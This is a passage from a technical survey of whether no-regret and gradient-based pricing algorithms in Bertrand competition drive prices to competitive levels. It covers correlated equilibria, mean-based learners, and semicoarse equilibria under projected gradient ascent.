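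The only prices that remain are cost, one step above cost and two steps above cost. The firms must also post the same price, because if a firm's rival sometimes posts one step above cost when the firm posts two, the firm would gain by posting one step instead. Each firm earns $D(c+1/k)/(2k)$ in rounds when both post one step above cost and $D(c+2/k)/k$ in rounds when both post two, and neither amount exceeds the bound.

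On the small grid with fixed demand and no costs, the bound is 0.10. Each firm earns that profit in the equilibrium where both post 0.2, so no smaller bound holds in general. With demand $1-p$ the bound is 0.09, but the most a firm can earn in a CE is 0.045, when both post 0.1. Both firms can price two steps above cost in a CE only if demand is the same there as at one step above cost. If prices are in whole cents up to one dollar, each of two firms earns at most one cent per round in a CE, compared with about 37 cents in the best CCE.

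Economists had reached similar conclusions earlier. *Correlated Equilibrium of Bertrand Competition* (Wu, 2008) showed that the CE is unique and coincides with the Nash equilibrium when demand is linear and all firms have the same constant cost. *Correlated equilibria in homogeneous good Bertrand competition* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2015) proved this for continuous prices and any demand function that never increases with price, provided the monopoly price is finite. With continuous prices, there may be no highest recommendation that occurs with positive probability, so Jann and Schottmüller consider a range of high recommendations. Suppose the highest transaction price is $\bar p$ and costs are zero, and let a firm replace every recommendation in the top quarter, from $\tfrac34\bar p$ to $\bar p$, with $\tfrac34\bar p$. When it would have sold anyway, it loses at most a quarter of its price.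 But it also wins the rounds in which its rival's price was in the top quarter and slightly lower than its own, which by symmetry are just as common, and this gain outweighs the loss.

Jann and Schottmüller point out that the result does not follow from simpler reasoning about which prices a rational firm might choose. If the rival charges exactly cost, every price at or above cost earns zero, so all of them are best replies. That reasoning does work under smooth demand. Nisan and Zerah show that a learner with no swap regret must stop using any price that some other price has beaten in almost every past round. Once both firms drop such prices, other prices become inferior against those that remain and are dropped too. In their smooth-demand market, this removes prices from both ends of the grid until only those within two grid steps of the competitive equilibrium are left.

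### How small swap regret has to be

After finitely many rounds, firms still have some swap regret, and a calculation shows how much it matters. Take two firms without costs, fixed demand and a very fine grid. Let $G(a)$ be the share of rounds in which both prices exceed $a$, and suppose one firm had posted $a$ whenever it posted more than $a$. It would have undercut its rival and earned $a$ in each of those rounds. The other firm could have done the same if it alone had changed its prices. Adding the results of these two separate changes gives $2aG(a)$, while the firms actually earned $aG(a)+\int_a^1 G(x)\,dx$ in total in those rounds. If each firm's swap regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$, the difference cannot exceed $2\varepsilon$, so

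$$aG(a)\;\leq\;2\varepsilon+\int_a^1 G(x)\,dx .$$

Solving this from the top price downwards gives $G(a)\leq 2\varepsilon/a^2$, and an average transaction price of at most $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

With a swap regret of 0.01, the transaction price exceeds half the monopoly price in at most 8 per cent of rounds and averages at most 0.28. With a swap regret of 0.0001, it averages at most 0.03. Regret bounds fall with the square root of the number of rounds, so this bound on the average price falls with the fourth root, and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. Actual learners may reach low prices much sooner.

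### One firm with low swap regret is not enough

If only one of two firms has no swap regret and the other merely has no external regret, prices can stay high. Maiti and colleagues prove this for fixed demand with the following distribution. Count prices in steps above cost, let $k_0=k(1-c)$ be the top price in these units, and choose a lowest price $M$. Firm 1, the one with no swap regret, posts price $j$ with probability

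$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{M+1} & \text{if } j=M,\\[2mm] \dfrac{M}{j(j+1)} & \text{if } M<j<k_0-1,\\[2mm] \dfrac{M}{k_0-1} & \text{if } j=k_0-1.\end{cases}$$

The weights make the probability of a price of at least $i$ equal to $M/i$, for any $i$ from $M$ to $k_0-1$. This is the $B/p$ distribution on a grid. When firm 1 posts $i$, firm 2 posts $i+1$ half the time and $i/2$, rounded down, the rest of the time.

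Suppose prices are set in whole cents, costs are zero and firm 1 posts 0.80. Firm 2 then posts 0.81 or 0.40 with equal probability, so firm 1 sells half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If firm 1 posted 0.79, it would still sell only half the time. To win the whole market every time, it would have to post 0.39, and it would then earn only 0.39. At 0.81 it would tie half the time and earn about 0.20. The same comparison holds at every price firm 1 posts, so it has no swap regret.

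Any fixed price $i$ earns firm 2 at most $(i/k)\times(M/i)=M/k$. If firm 2 follows the arrangement, it sells half the time at about half of firm 1's margin, so it earns about a quarter of firm 1's average margin. Firm 1's average margin is roughly $(M/k)(1+\ln(k_0/M))$, so firm 2 has no external regret if $1+\ln(k_0/M)\geq 4$, or $M\leq k_0/e^3$. However, its swap regret is large. Firm 2 posts 0.81 only when firm 1 posts 0.80, so it never sells at that price, but replacing 0.81 with 0.79 would win it the whole market every time.

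Maiti and colleagues leave a wide margin for rounding and set $M$ near $k_0/e^{10}$, which guarantees profits of only a few thousandths or hundredths of a per cent of the monopoly level. Much larger profits are possible. On a very fine grid without costs, $M=k_0/e^3$ gives firm 1 about 10 per cent of the monopoly profit and firm 2 about 5 per cent. If firm 2 varies its discount, $M$ can rise to $k_0/e^{e-1}$ and each firm can earn 18 per cent. When firm 1 charges $x$, firm 2 then prices just above $x$ with probability $1/e$ and otherwise charges a price $y$ between $x/e$ and $x$, with density $x/(ey^2)$.

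The theorem shows that some pair of learners keeps prices high. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether every learner with no swap regret has a rival with no external regret that can keep prices high against it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a rival free to optimise against such a learner can do so.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose defining non-collusive pricing as pricing with low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, and develop a test for it that auditors can apply to a seller's data. They reject low external regret as a standard because an opponent can manipulate an algorithm that has only low external regret into charging high prices. In the mixed market above, firm 1 would meet the stricter standard while customers still paid high prices, so an auditor would have to examine both sellers. Hartline and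 colleagues also find that a seller can pass their test by pretending its costs are higher than they are.

### Two are enough in a larger market

When three or more firms have equal costs, two firms with no swap regret are enough to bring prices down. Maiti and colleagues prove that every firm's profit is then at most $D(c+1/k)/k$, the same bound as in a duopoly, even if the other firms meet no regret standard.

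Let $m$ be the highest transaction price that ever occurs, and suppose it is at least three steps above cost and customers still buy at that price. If one of the two firms posted more than $m$ in a round with transaction price $m$, its posted price would be one that never sells, and it would gain by replacing that price with $m$. Both firms must therefore post $m$ in all such rounds. Each then gets at most half the market and would gain by moving down one step, as in the duopoly. So $m$ is at most two steps above cost.

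The other firms cannot keep the transaction price up, because they sell nothing at a high price. They can still push it down, even below cost, because the theorem does not limit their losses.

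## Mean-based learning: high prices are eliminated one after another

In the 20-round schedule that leaves two firms without external regret, both post a price of 1 in seven rounds, although always posting 1 would have earned little more than half as much as always posting 0.4. The firms avoid regret only because each posts 1 exactly when its rival does. Many standard algorithms could not follow such a schedule. They compare prices by their average profit over all past rounds, so they would soon stop posting 1. Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg defined this class of algorithms in 2018 and called it mean-based.

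### Which algorithms are mean-based

Before round $t$, the average past profit of price $p$ for firm $i$ is

$$\bar u_i^t(p)=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}u_i(p,p_{-i}^s).$$

A price's average profit covers every past round, including those in which the firm posted a different price. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence $\gamma_t$, falling to zero, such that whenever the average profit of some other price exceeds that of $p$ by more than $\gamma_t$, the algorithm posts $p$ with probability at most $\gamma_t$. With a smaller $\gamma_t$, the algorithm responds to smaller differences and posts inferior prices less often. For algorithms that know the number of rounds $T$ in advance, a variant of the definition uses a threshold that depends on $T$ instead of $t$.

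Whether a familiar algorithm is mean-based depends on its step size, which controls how strongly it reacts to profits, and its exploration rate, the share of rounds in which it picks a price at random.

| Algorithm | Version | Mean-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Constant step size, tuned to a known number of rounds | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights | Current step size $1/\sqrt{t}$, applied to each price's total past profit | Yes |
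| Multiplicative weights | Each round's profit multiplied by that round's own step size, $1/\sqrt{s}$ in round $s$ | No |
| Follow the perturbed leader | Tuned to a known number of rounds | Yes |
| Exp3 | Exploration that fades slowly enough | Yes |
| Exp3 | Fixed exploration rate | No |

The second and third rows look almost the same, and both versions are called Hedge. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, prove that the second is mean-based, while Nisan and Zerah point out that the third is not. The third version differs by giving early rounds more weight than late ones. With steps of $1/\sqrt{s}$, the first quarter of the rounds carries half of the weight. Suppose price A would have earned 1 more than price B in each of those early rounds and 0.5 less in every round since. B is ahead by 0.125 per round on average, but the third version still strongly favours A.

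Exp3 with fixed exploration is not mean-based, because it keeps posting every price however badly that price has done. If it explores in 10 per cent of rounds on a grid of ten prices, it posts each price at least 1 per cent of the time. Bichler and colleagues still use this version in most of their simulations, because the exploration rate of the known mean-based versions falls too slowly to be practical.

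Being mean-based is different from having low regret. Durmann and Kleber construct an example where profits alternate between two actions so that a mean-based learner can pick the worse one in every round. They also give a version of Exp3 that is mean-based and has no external regret in the long run. However, Nisan and Zerah cite a proof that no algorithm without swap regret can be mean-based, so a separate argument is needed to show that mean-based learners reach low prices.

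### Removing prices from the top

That route eliminates prices in rounds. A firm's belief is a probability distribution over its rivals' prices. The first round removes every price that is not a best reply to any belief. Each later round removes every price that is not a best reply to any belief about the remaining prices, and the process stops when a round removes nothing. The prices left are the correlated rationalizable prices. "Correlated" means that a firm may believe its rivals' prices move together, which matters only when it has at least two rivals. In a finite game, a price is never a best reply exactly when some other price, or some mixture of other prices, earns strictly more against every combination of prices the rivals might set.

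In this example, two firms have no costs, face demand $1-p$ and choose from the prices 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The table shows the prices being eliminated in order, starting with the highest. Each row shows what a firm would earn if its rival posted the highest remaining price.

| Highest remaining price | Profit from matching it | Profit from the next price down | Profit from 0.1 | Equal mixture of the last two |
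|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.165 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the rival is cheaper, the highest remaining price earns nothing, while 0.1 always earns at least 0.045. The price 0.1 alone is enough to eliminate 1, 0.9 and 0.8. It does not eliminate 0.7, which earns 0.105 when the rival also posts 0.7. Undercutting to 0.6 would earn far more in that case, but 0.6 is no better than 0.7 when the rival posts, for example, 0.1, because both earn nothing. An equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.6 beats 0.7 in every case. The same kind of mixture eliminates 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Finally, 0.1 alone eliminates 0.2 and is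 the only price left.

A mean-based firm does not have to play these mixtures. If a mixture of two prices has a higher average profit than 0.7, at least one of the two prices does too. If the rival has posted 0.7 in 90 per cent of past rounds and 0.1 in the rest, 0.7 would have earned 0.0945 per round, 0.1 would have earned 0.0855 and 0.6 would have earned 0.216. If the rival has posted 0.7 in only 1 per cent of rounds and 0.1 in the rest, 0.6 would have earned barely more than 0.7, but 0.1 would have earned 0.044 more. The firm has a reason to give up 0.7 in both cases because a lower price would have earned clearly more.

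With fixed demand, the elimination stops one step earlier. Against a rival at 0.3, a firm earns 0.15 by matching and 0.175 by playing 0.2 with probability 3/4 and 0.1 with probability 1/4, so 0.3 is eliminated. But 0.2 survives along with 0.1, because a firm whose rival charges 0.2 earns the same by matching as by undercutting to 0.1. A third firm breaks this tie, as it does for the Nash equilibria.

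### When cost is on the grid

If the grid also includes the price 0, which equals cost, the process never eliminates any price. As Jann and Schottmüller pointed out, every price is a best reply to a rival who charges cost. This includes 0 itself, so 0 survives every round, and therefore so does every other price.

This is why Bichler and colleagues start their grid above cost. The lowest price then earns something against every rival, which makes it possible to rule out prices that earn nothing. If cost is added to the grid, the elimination argument does not determine which posted prices will persist, but this does not mean that customers pay more. A price of 1 is justified by the belief that the rival sells at cost, and if the rival does so, the transaction price is 0.

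### The convergence theorem

Bichler and colleagues prove that if every player in a finite game uses a mean-based algorithm, play converges to the correlated rationalizable actions. It converges in time average with probability one, and also in the last iterate. The players may use different mean-based algorithms and receive only bandit feedback. The proof builds on earlier work on mean-based bidding in auctions.

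For the Bertrand game with equal costs and demand $1-p$, they show that only the lowest price survives elimination. This holds for any number of firms if the grid starts above cost and each step is no larger than the margin at the price below it. Mean-based firms therefore end up at the lowest price, which is also the only Nash equilibrium. With smooth demand that is linear in prices, at most two neighbouring prices survive, on either side of the continuous game's equilibrium price.

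The proof must account for firms learning from their whole history, including rounds before the last elimination. It uses what the paper calls the competition constant, $\delta$. At each stage of elimination, and for every belief about the remaining prices, an eliminated price earns at least $\delta$ less than the best alternative. The constant is positive because the grid is finite.

1. Suppose a firm's rivals have kept to the remaining prices in a large share $P$ of past rounds. In those rounds, some alternative beat the price due for elimination by at least $\delta$ on average. In the others, it fell behind by at most $\Delta$, the largest possible difference in profit. Its overall lead is at least $\delta P-\Delta(1-P)$, which is at least $\delta/2$ if the rivals strayed in no more than a share $\delta/(2(\delta+\Delta))$ of the rounds.
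2. Once $\gamma_t$ is below $\delta/2$, the firm posts the eliminated price with probability at most $\gamma_t$. All firms do the same, so new rounds contain few such prices.
3. After enough new rounds, the old ones are a negligible part of the history, and the next elimination can begin. Firms still explore at random, but a concentration inequality shows that long runs of bad luck become extremely unlikely as the periods grow.

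How long this takes depends heavily on $\delta$. The proof removes together all prices that are not best replies, so on the ten-price grid with demand $1-p$, it first removes the prices from 0.6 to 1. The closest comparison is between 0.6 and the monopoly price of 0.5. If the rival posts 0.1 in 78 per cent of rounds and a price above 0.6 in the rest, 0.6 earns about 0.0527, while 0.5 and 0.1 both earn about 0.0549. The competition constant is this difference, 0.9 per cent of the monopoly profit.

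$\delta$ falls with the cube of the grid step because two effects combine. Profit is almost flat near the monopoly price, so the difference in profit between neighbouring prices there shrinks with the square of the step. The lowest price on the grid also earns less when the step is smaller, which weakens the other alternative. With 100 prices, $\delta$ is about 0.0008 per cent of the monopoly profit, a thousandth of its value with ten, and the number of stages rises from 5 to 50.

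The first stage of the proof therefore requires rivals to have kept to the remaining prices in all but four past rounds in a thousand on the ten-price grid, and all but four in a million on the finer one. To make older rounds negligible enough, the proof lengthens the history by a factor of at least 460 at each stage on the ten-price grid, which multiplies the initial period by about 20 trillion over five stages. These figures come from a worst-case argument for all finite games, and actual learning can be far quicker. Bichler and colleagues simulated two mean-based algorithms in a duopoly with smooth linear demand and 21 prices. Multiplicative weights, with full feedback, reached competitive prices within a few rounds. Mean-based Exp3, with bandit feedback, took noticeably longer to reach them.

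### Noise and late entry

The theorem still holds when profits are noisy, as long as the noise is bounded, independent from round to round and zero on average. Such noise largely cancels out of the averages, and the proof works with a slightly smaller lead.

It also allows firms to enter at different times. An incumbent has played only a fixed number of rounds before the last entry, so their influence on its average payoffs fades, but this can be slow. Suppose a firm with demand $1-p$ and ten prices has been alone in the market. In each of those rounds, a price of 0.5 would have earned it 0.25 and a price of 0.1 only 0.09. If an entrant then posts 0.1 in every round, the incumbent can earn 0.045 by matching it and nothing at any other price. The average payoff from 0.1 overtakes that from 0.5 only after 3.6 times as many rounds as the monopoly lasted. With 100 prices and an entrant at 0.01,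 the factor is about 49.

Bichler and colleagues simulated late entry in a market with smooth demand, with the second firm arriving after 50,000 of 250,000 rounds. By then the incumbent had learned to charge a high price. It began cutting that price as soon as the second firm entered, but neither Exp3 nor Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method, had fully returned to the competitive price by the end. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns play over an unlimited number of rounds. The theorem may also not apply here, because Thompson sampling is not known to be mean-based and the version of Exp3 they usually use has fixed exploration and step size. They add that an incumbent's probability of trying a low price can become so small that a computer treats it as zero, and then more rounds would not help.

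### A limit on speed

Durmann and Kleber prove that $\gamma_t$ cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ under bandit feedback when the algorithm does not know how many rounds it will play. Slow learning is therefore partly unavoidable in this setting.

The argument compares two environments. In the first, action A earns 0.5 per round from some point on, while action B earns nothing. The second is identical until A is clearly ahead, when B starts to earn 1 per round. In both environments, the algorithm must almost stop choosing B once A has a clear lead. In the second, it must later almost stop choosing A, because B has overtaken it, but it can detect the change only by trying B.

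About $4\gamma_t t$ rounds pass between these two moments. If the algorithm is in the first environment, it may try B with probability at most $\gamma_t$ in each of these rounds, so the expected number of trials is at most about $4\gamma_t^2t$. If this is well below one, the algorithm will probably miss the change, so $\gamma_t$ must be at least about $1/(2\sqrt{t})$.

The best rates that Durmann and Kleber prove for their own bandit algorithms are slower, of order $(\ln t/t)^{1/4}$. With ten prices and profits measured in units of the monopoly profit, $\gamma_t$ has to fall below 0.0044 before the convergence proof can start. A rate of $1/(2\sqrt{t})$ would take about 13,000 rounds to reach that level. Their rate for multiplicative weights with full feedback would take about 2.9 million rounds, and their rate for Exp3 about $10^{17}$. On a grid of 100 prices, even the fastest possible rate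 would take 15 billion rounds.

Durmann and Kleber also ran their algorithms in a Bertrand duopoly where the lower-priced firm gets all the demand, which falls linearly with price. The prices were 0, 0.1, …, 1 and each firm's cost was 0.1, so there were two pure-strategy equilibria, at 0.1 and 0.2. Over ten runs, Exp3 moved quickly and consistently towards the equilibrium at 0.2, both in a mean-based version and in one with faster-fading exploration that may not be mean-based. The theorem does not predict this result, although Durmann and Kleber describe the mean-based version as guaranteed to converge in this game. Because cost is on the grid, elimination removes only the price 0. The experiment is better read as evidence that mean-based learners can reach low prices even where the elimination argument fails.

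A mean-based variant of $\varepsilon$-greedy, an algorithm that usually picks the best-looking price and otherwise explores, remained much further from equilibrium. This may be because the variant treats prices as equally good if their estimated average profits are within $(\ln t/t)^{1/4}$ of the leader's, a margin that is still 0.084 after 250,000 rounds. If maximum demand is 1, each firm earns only 0.04 in the equilibrium at 0.2, and the algorithm would need about six million rounds to detect a difference of 0.04.

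### Domination-avoiding learners

The third version of multiplicative weights in the table, which gives early rounds more weight, is common in practice, but the convergence theorem does not cover it. Nisan and Zerah cover it with a weaker requirement. They call a price $\delta$-dominated if a single other price has done strictly better in all but a share $\delta$ of past rounds. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the competition constant.) A learner is domination-avoiding if, for a small enough $\delta$, it posts such prices in only an arbitrarily small share of rounds in the long run.

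Mean-based algorithms meet this requirement in any finite game, as do algorithms with no swap regret. So does a learner that runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each situation, such as each pair of prices in the previous round. Nisan and Zerah prove that when all players are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play actions removed by repeated elimination tends to zero, provided that each elimination uses a single better action and not a mixture.

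In the paper's market with smooth demand, such eliminations leave only prices close to the competitive equilibrium, which explains why multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader reached it in the simulations. Both algorithms used a constant step size of 0.005. Under multiplicative weights, a price that earns just 0.01 less per round than another has a relative weight of $e^{-50}$ after the million rounds, so even small differences mattered over that horizon. The high prices elsewhere in the paper, from Q-learning and from the constructed CCE, come from learners that are not domination-avoiding. The CCE, for instance, requires both firms to keep returning to a price of 100 even though 95 would have earned more in every round.

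Under all-or-nothing demand, the restriction to single prices makes a large difference. On the ten-price grid with demand $1-p$, the price 0.1 removes 1, 0.9 and 0.8, but only a mixture can remove 0.7, so everything from 0.1 to 0.7 survives. With fixed demand, no price can be removed. Two domination-avoiding firms could then repeat the 20-round schedule with an average transaction price of 0.67, if each switched to a mean-based algorithm as soon as its rival departed from the schedule. No single price beats any of 1, 0.4 or 0.6 in more than 13 of the 20 rounds. A mean-based firm would still abandon 1, because 1 earns far less on average than 0.4.

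## Gradient learning: why projected gradient ascent reaches competitive prices

A firm can also learn by gradient ascent, adjusting its pricing in small steps in the direction that raises profit fastest. Under all-or-nothing demand, applying this to the price itself is not useful, because profit jumps at a rival's price and its slope does not reflect the gain from undercutting. When the firm charges less than its rivals and less than the monopoly price, a slightly higher price earns more, so the slope is positive. When it charges more than a rival, it sells nothing, so the slope is zero.

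Smooth demand has no such jump, so a firm can follow the slope of its profit with respect to its own price. *No-regret Learning in Price Competitions under Consumer Reference Effects* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang, 2020) proves that two firms learning this way under linear demand converge to a stable Nash equilibrium if their step sizes shrink at a moderate rate, and also with some constant step sizes.

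Under all-or-nothing demand, the firm can instead adjust the probabilities with which it posts each price, following the gradient of its expected profit. Expected profit is the average of the profits at each price, weighted by these probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them.

### The update rule

Let $x_i^t$ be the list of firm $i$'s probabilities in round $t$, and let $u_i^t$ be the list of profits that each price would have earned on average against the rivals' strategies in that round. Projected gradient ascent sets

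$$x_i^{t+1}=\Pi\left[x_i^t+\eta_t\,u_i^t\right],$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the nearest valid probability distribution. To find it, the firm subtracts the same amount from every entry and raises any negative entry to zero, choosing the amount so that the entries add up to one.

Suppose a firm has no costs, faces fixed demand and chooses among the prices 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while its only rival posts 0.3. With a step size of 1, which is much larger than usual, one update looks like this:

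| | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Profit against a rival at 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| New probability, after subtracting 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A price gains probability if it earns more than the three prices do on average, and loses probability if it earns less. After three more such steps, the price 0.1 has no probability left and the other two have 0.5 each. The next step would make the probability of 0.1 negative, so the firm sets it to zero and subtracts 0.175 from the other two, which leaves 0.2 with probability 0.525 and 0.3 with 0.475. From then on, the earnings of 0.3 are compared only with those of 0.2, and 0.3 starts to lose probability.

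### Why the method is not mean-based

Multiplicative weights keeps a running total of how well each price would have done, so a price that has fallen far behind must make up its whole deficit before the firm returns to it. Under projected gradient ascent, most of that deficit disappears because a price's probability cannot fall below zero, however badly the price would have done.

Ahunbay and Bichler use this to show that the method is not mean-based. In their counterexample, one action earns 0 for a long time while the others earn 1, and then the payoffs switch. With two actions, step sizes of $1/\sqrt{t}$ and a switch after 10,000 rounds, the first action has probability zero at the switch. It then gains about 0.005 per round and reaches probability 1 after 201 rounds. Its average past payoff is still only 0.02, against 0.98 for the other action, so a mean-based algorithm would almost never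 choose it. The same argument works for constant steps and for step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$ with $0 < a < 1$.

The same thing happens in the pricing game. Suppose the rival in the example above posts 0.3 for 10,000 rounds and then 0.1 in every round. With steps of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the firm needs about 4,400 rounds after the cut to move entirely from 0.2 to 0.1. At that point, 0.2 would have earned an average of 0.14 per round over the whole history, and 0.1 only 0.085. The average profit of 0.1 overtakes that of 0.2 only 20,000 rounds after the cut.

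The convergence theorem for mean-based learners therefore does not apply. Projected gradient ascent also does not guarantee low swap regret. Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that it guarantees low external regret, but this does not rule out high prices.

### The tests that gradient ascent passes

Ahunbay and Bichler close this gap by showing that projected gradient ascent satisfies more conditions than low external regret. In the long run, a firm that uses it cannot gain on average from either of two types of replacement:

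- **Set replacement.** Choose a set of prices. Whenever the firm would have posted one of them, it draws a price from outside the set instead, with equal probabilities. It leaves all other prices unchanged.
- **Cycle replacement.** Arrange some of the prices in a ring. Whenever the firm would have posted one of them, it tosses a coin and posts one of that price's two neighbours in the ring. If the ring has only two prices, the firm swaps them.

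A joint distribution of prices is a semicoarse equilibrium if no firm gains from any replacement of these types. When firms use projected gradient ascent, their long-run play approaches the set of semicoarse equilibria.

The 20-round schedule of 0.4, 0.6 and 1, which has an average transaction price of 0.67, fails one of the new tests. In this test, one firm keeps the prices 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and replaces any other price with a random draw from these three, each equally likely. This changes only the seven rounds at 1, where the firm now earns (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63 on average instead of 0.5. Its expected total profit rises from 6.7 to 7.6, so two firms that learn by projected gradient ascent cannot keep to this schedule.

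A grid with three prices is small enough that we can list every test. Suppose two firms with zero costs both repeat the cycle 0.1, 0.2, 0.3. The table shows what one firm would earn over the three rounds under each replacement if its rival's prices stayed the same.

| Replacement | Fixed demand | Demand $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.230 |
| Every price becomes 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Every price becomes 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
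| Every price becomes 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| 0.3 becomes 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 becomes 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| 0.1 becomes 0.2 or 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.185 |
| Swap 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| Swap 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| Swap 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.205 |
| Each price becomes one of the other two | 0.200 | 0.170 |

With fixed demand, no replacement earns more than 0.3, so the cycle is a semicoarse equilibrium. It is not a CE, because a firm that replaced 0.3 with 0.2 and changed nothing else would earn 0.35. With demand $1-p$, two replacements are profitable, and the cycle is neither a semicoarse equilibrium nor a CCE.

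In general, the set of semicoarse equilibria contains every CE and lies within the set of CCEs. In a CE, no price-by-price replacement is profitable, and a lottery over replacements earns no more than the best replacement in it, so every CE passes all the tests for a semicoarse equilibrium. Every semicoarse equilibrium is a CCE because the set replacements include replacing all prices but one with that one. Ahunbay and Bichler in places call the set a subset of the CEs, which contradicts their definition, because it requires only some of the tests for a CE and so admits more distributions.

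### Where the tests come from

A gradient learner passes the test that replaces the price 0.3 with an even lottery over 0.1 and 0.2. To see why, let $x$ be the probability that the firm posts 0.3 in a given round, and let $g$ be the extra profit that the lottery would have earned in that round compared with 0.3. The replacement would have raised the firm's expected profit in that round by $xg$.

As long as no probability reaches zero, the gradient step lowers $x$ by $\tfrac23\eta g$, so $x^2$ falls by about $\tfrac43\eta\,xg$, which is proportional to the missed gain. Because $x^2$ starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below zero, the missed gains over all rounds with a constant step size add up to at most $3/(4\eta)$, plus a correction proportional to $\eta T$ from the finite size of the steps. If $\eta$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, both terms grow only with $\sqrt{T}$, and the average missed gain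 per round tends to zero as $T$ grows.

*First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2024) generalises this argument. For any smooth function $h$ of the firm's probabilities, each gradient step changes $h$ by about $\eta$ times the rate at which the firm's profit would rise if it shifted its probabilities along the gradient of $h$. Over all rounds, these changes add up to the difference between the last and first values of $h$, which is bounded. So, on average over many rounds, the firm could gain little by shifting its probabilities along the gradient of any such function.

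To turn these conditions into tests on a joint distribution of prices, Ahunbay and Bichler use quadratic functions,

$$h(x)=\tfrac12\,x^{\top}Qx+q^{\top}x,$$

with a symmetric matrix $Q$. The gradient of a quadratic function is linear in the probabilities, so the firm can carry out the shift price by price. The number $Q_{ba}+q_b$ gives the rate at which probability moves from price $a$ to another price $b$. Two further conditions make the gradient point into the set of valid distributions:

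$$\sum_b\left(Q_{ba}+q_b\right)=0\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad Q_{ba}+q_b\geq 0\ \text{ for } b\neq a.$$

The first keeps the total probability at one. The second stops the shift from taking probability from a price that has none, so the projection in the update rule does no harm. Ahunbay and Bichler prove that every function of this kind yields a combination of set and cycle replacements.

Replacing 0.3 with 0.2 alone does not come from any such function. This matters when a learner's strategy goes round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The learner could always gain by replacing each action with the one that is about to become profitable. But no function of its strategy can rise all the way round a circle and return to its starting value, so nothing limits the total gain it misses. For every price-by-price replacement outside their list, Ahunbay and Bichler construct a game in which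 continuous gradient learning cycles in this way and the player keeps missing the gain. The construction requires at least two players to have three or more actions each. Therefore, no other replacement of this kind can be added to their list and hold in every game.

### Step sizes and speed

The step sizes must never increase, they must shrink more slowly than $1/t$, and their average must tend to zero. If the steps shrink too fast, the firm cannot move far enough to correct its early mistakes. If they stay large, the corrections for finite steps do not fade. Steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ meet all three conditions. The firms can use different step sizes because each test concerns only one firm's probabilities.

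*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof of a stronger result. Gradient learning passes a still larger family of tests, including some in which the replacement is not linear in the probabilities, and the guarantee holds whatever the rivals do. The proof also tracks a bounded quantity that falls whenever the firm misses a gain. Each strategy the firm could switch to has a score, equal to half its squared distance from the current strategy plus a penalty that depends on the test. The quantity is the lowest score, and the replacement is the strategy that attains it.

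The bound has the same form as the classical one for external regret. If a firm knows the number of rounds $T$ and tunes its step size to it, its average gain from any set replacement is at most

$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $D=\sqrt2$ is the greatest distance between two probability distributions and $G$ is the greatest possible length of the profit vector. For cycle replacements, the limit is twice as high. With fixed demand, no costs and 100 prices, $G$ is about 5.8, and the bound for set replacements falls to 0.01 after about 680,000 rounds. This lies between the 184,000 rounds for external regret under exponential weights and the 18.4 million for swap regret under Blum and Mansour's method. Gradient ascent thus passes tests that low external regret does not imply, without the cost of running a separate learner for every price.

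### Two theorems on competitive prices

Ahunbay and Bichler apply these tests to the Bertrand game on the grid $0, 1/n, \ldots, 1$, where each firm's cost is also on the grid. Their first theorem assumes that at least two firms share the lowest cost $c$, and that the profit of a firm that serves the whole market, $(p-c)D(p)$, is strictly concave from $c$ to 1. Strict concavity means that a price halfway between two others earns more than the average of their profits, and linear demand meets this condition. Under these assumptions, every price combination with positive probability in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which at least two of the lowest-cost firms post either $c$ or one step above it.

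The second theorem assumes that at least three firms share the lowest cost. Profit then needs to be only weakly concave, so it can be linear in price. This covers fixed demand, where each step up the grid adds the same amount to profit. Again, only Nash equilibria have positive probability.

In both cases, play converges to Nash equilibrium in time average. With two firms, demand $1-p$ and price steps of 0.1, play also stays at a competitive price once it has come close. If both firms post 0.1 at least 80 per cent of the time, that price earns each of them more than any other, so each further gradient step raises the probability of 0.1 until it reaches one.

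The grid may include the price equal to cost, unlike in the elimination argument for mean-based learners, because the tests apply to the prices rivals actually post rather than to a firm's possible beliefs about them. When a rival sells at cost, a firm with a high price loses nothing by switching to a lower price above cost, and the switch may be profitable in any round when the rival charges more.

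### The central calculation

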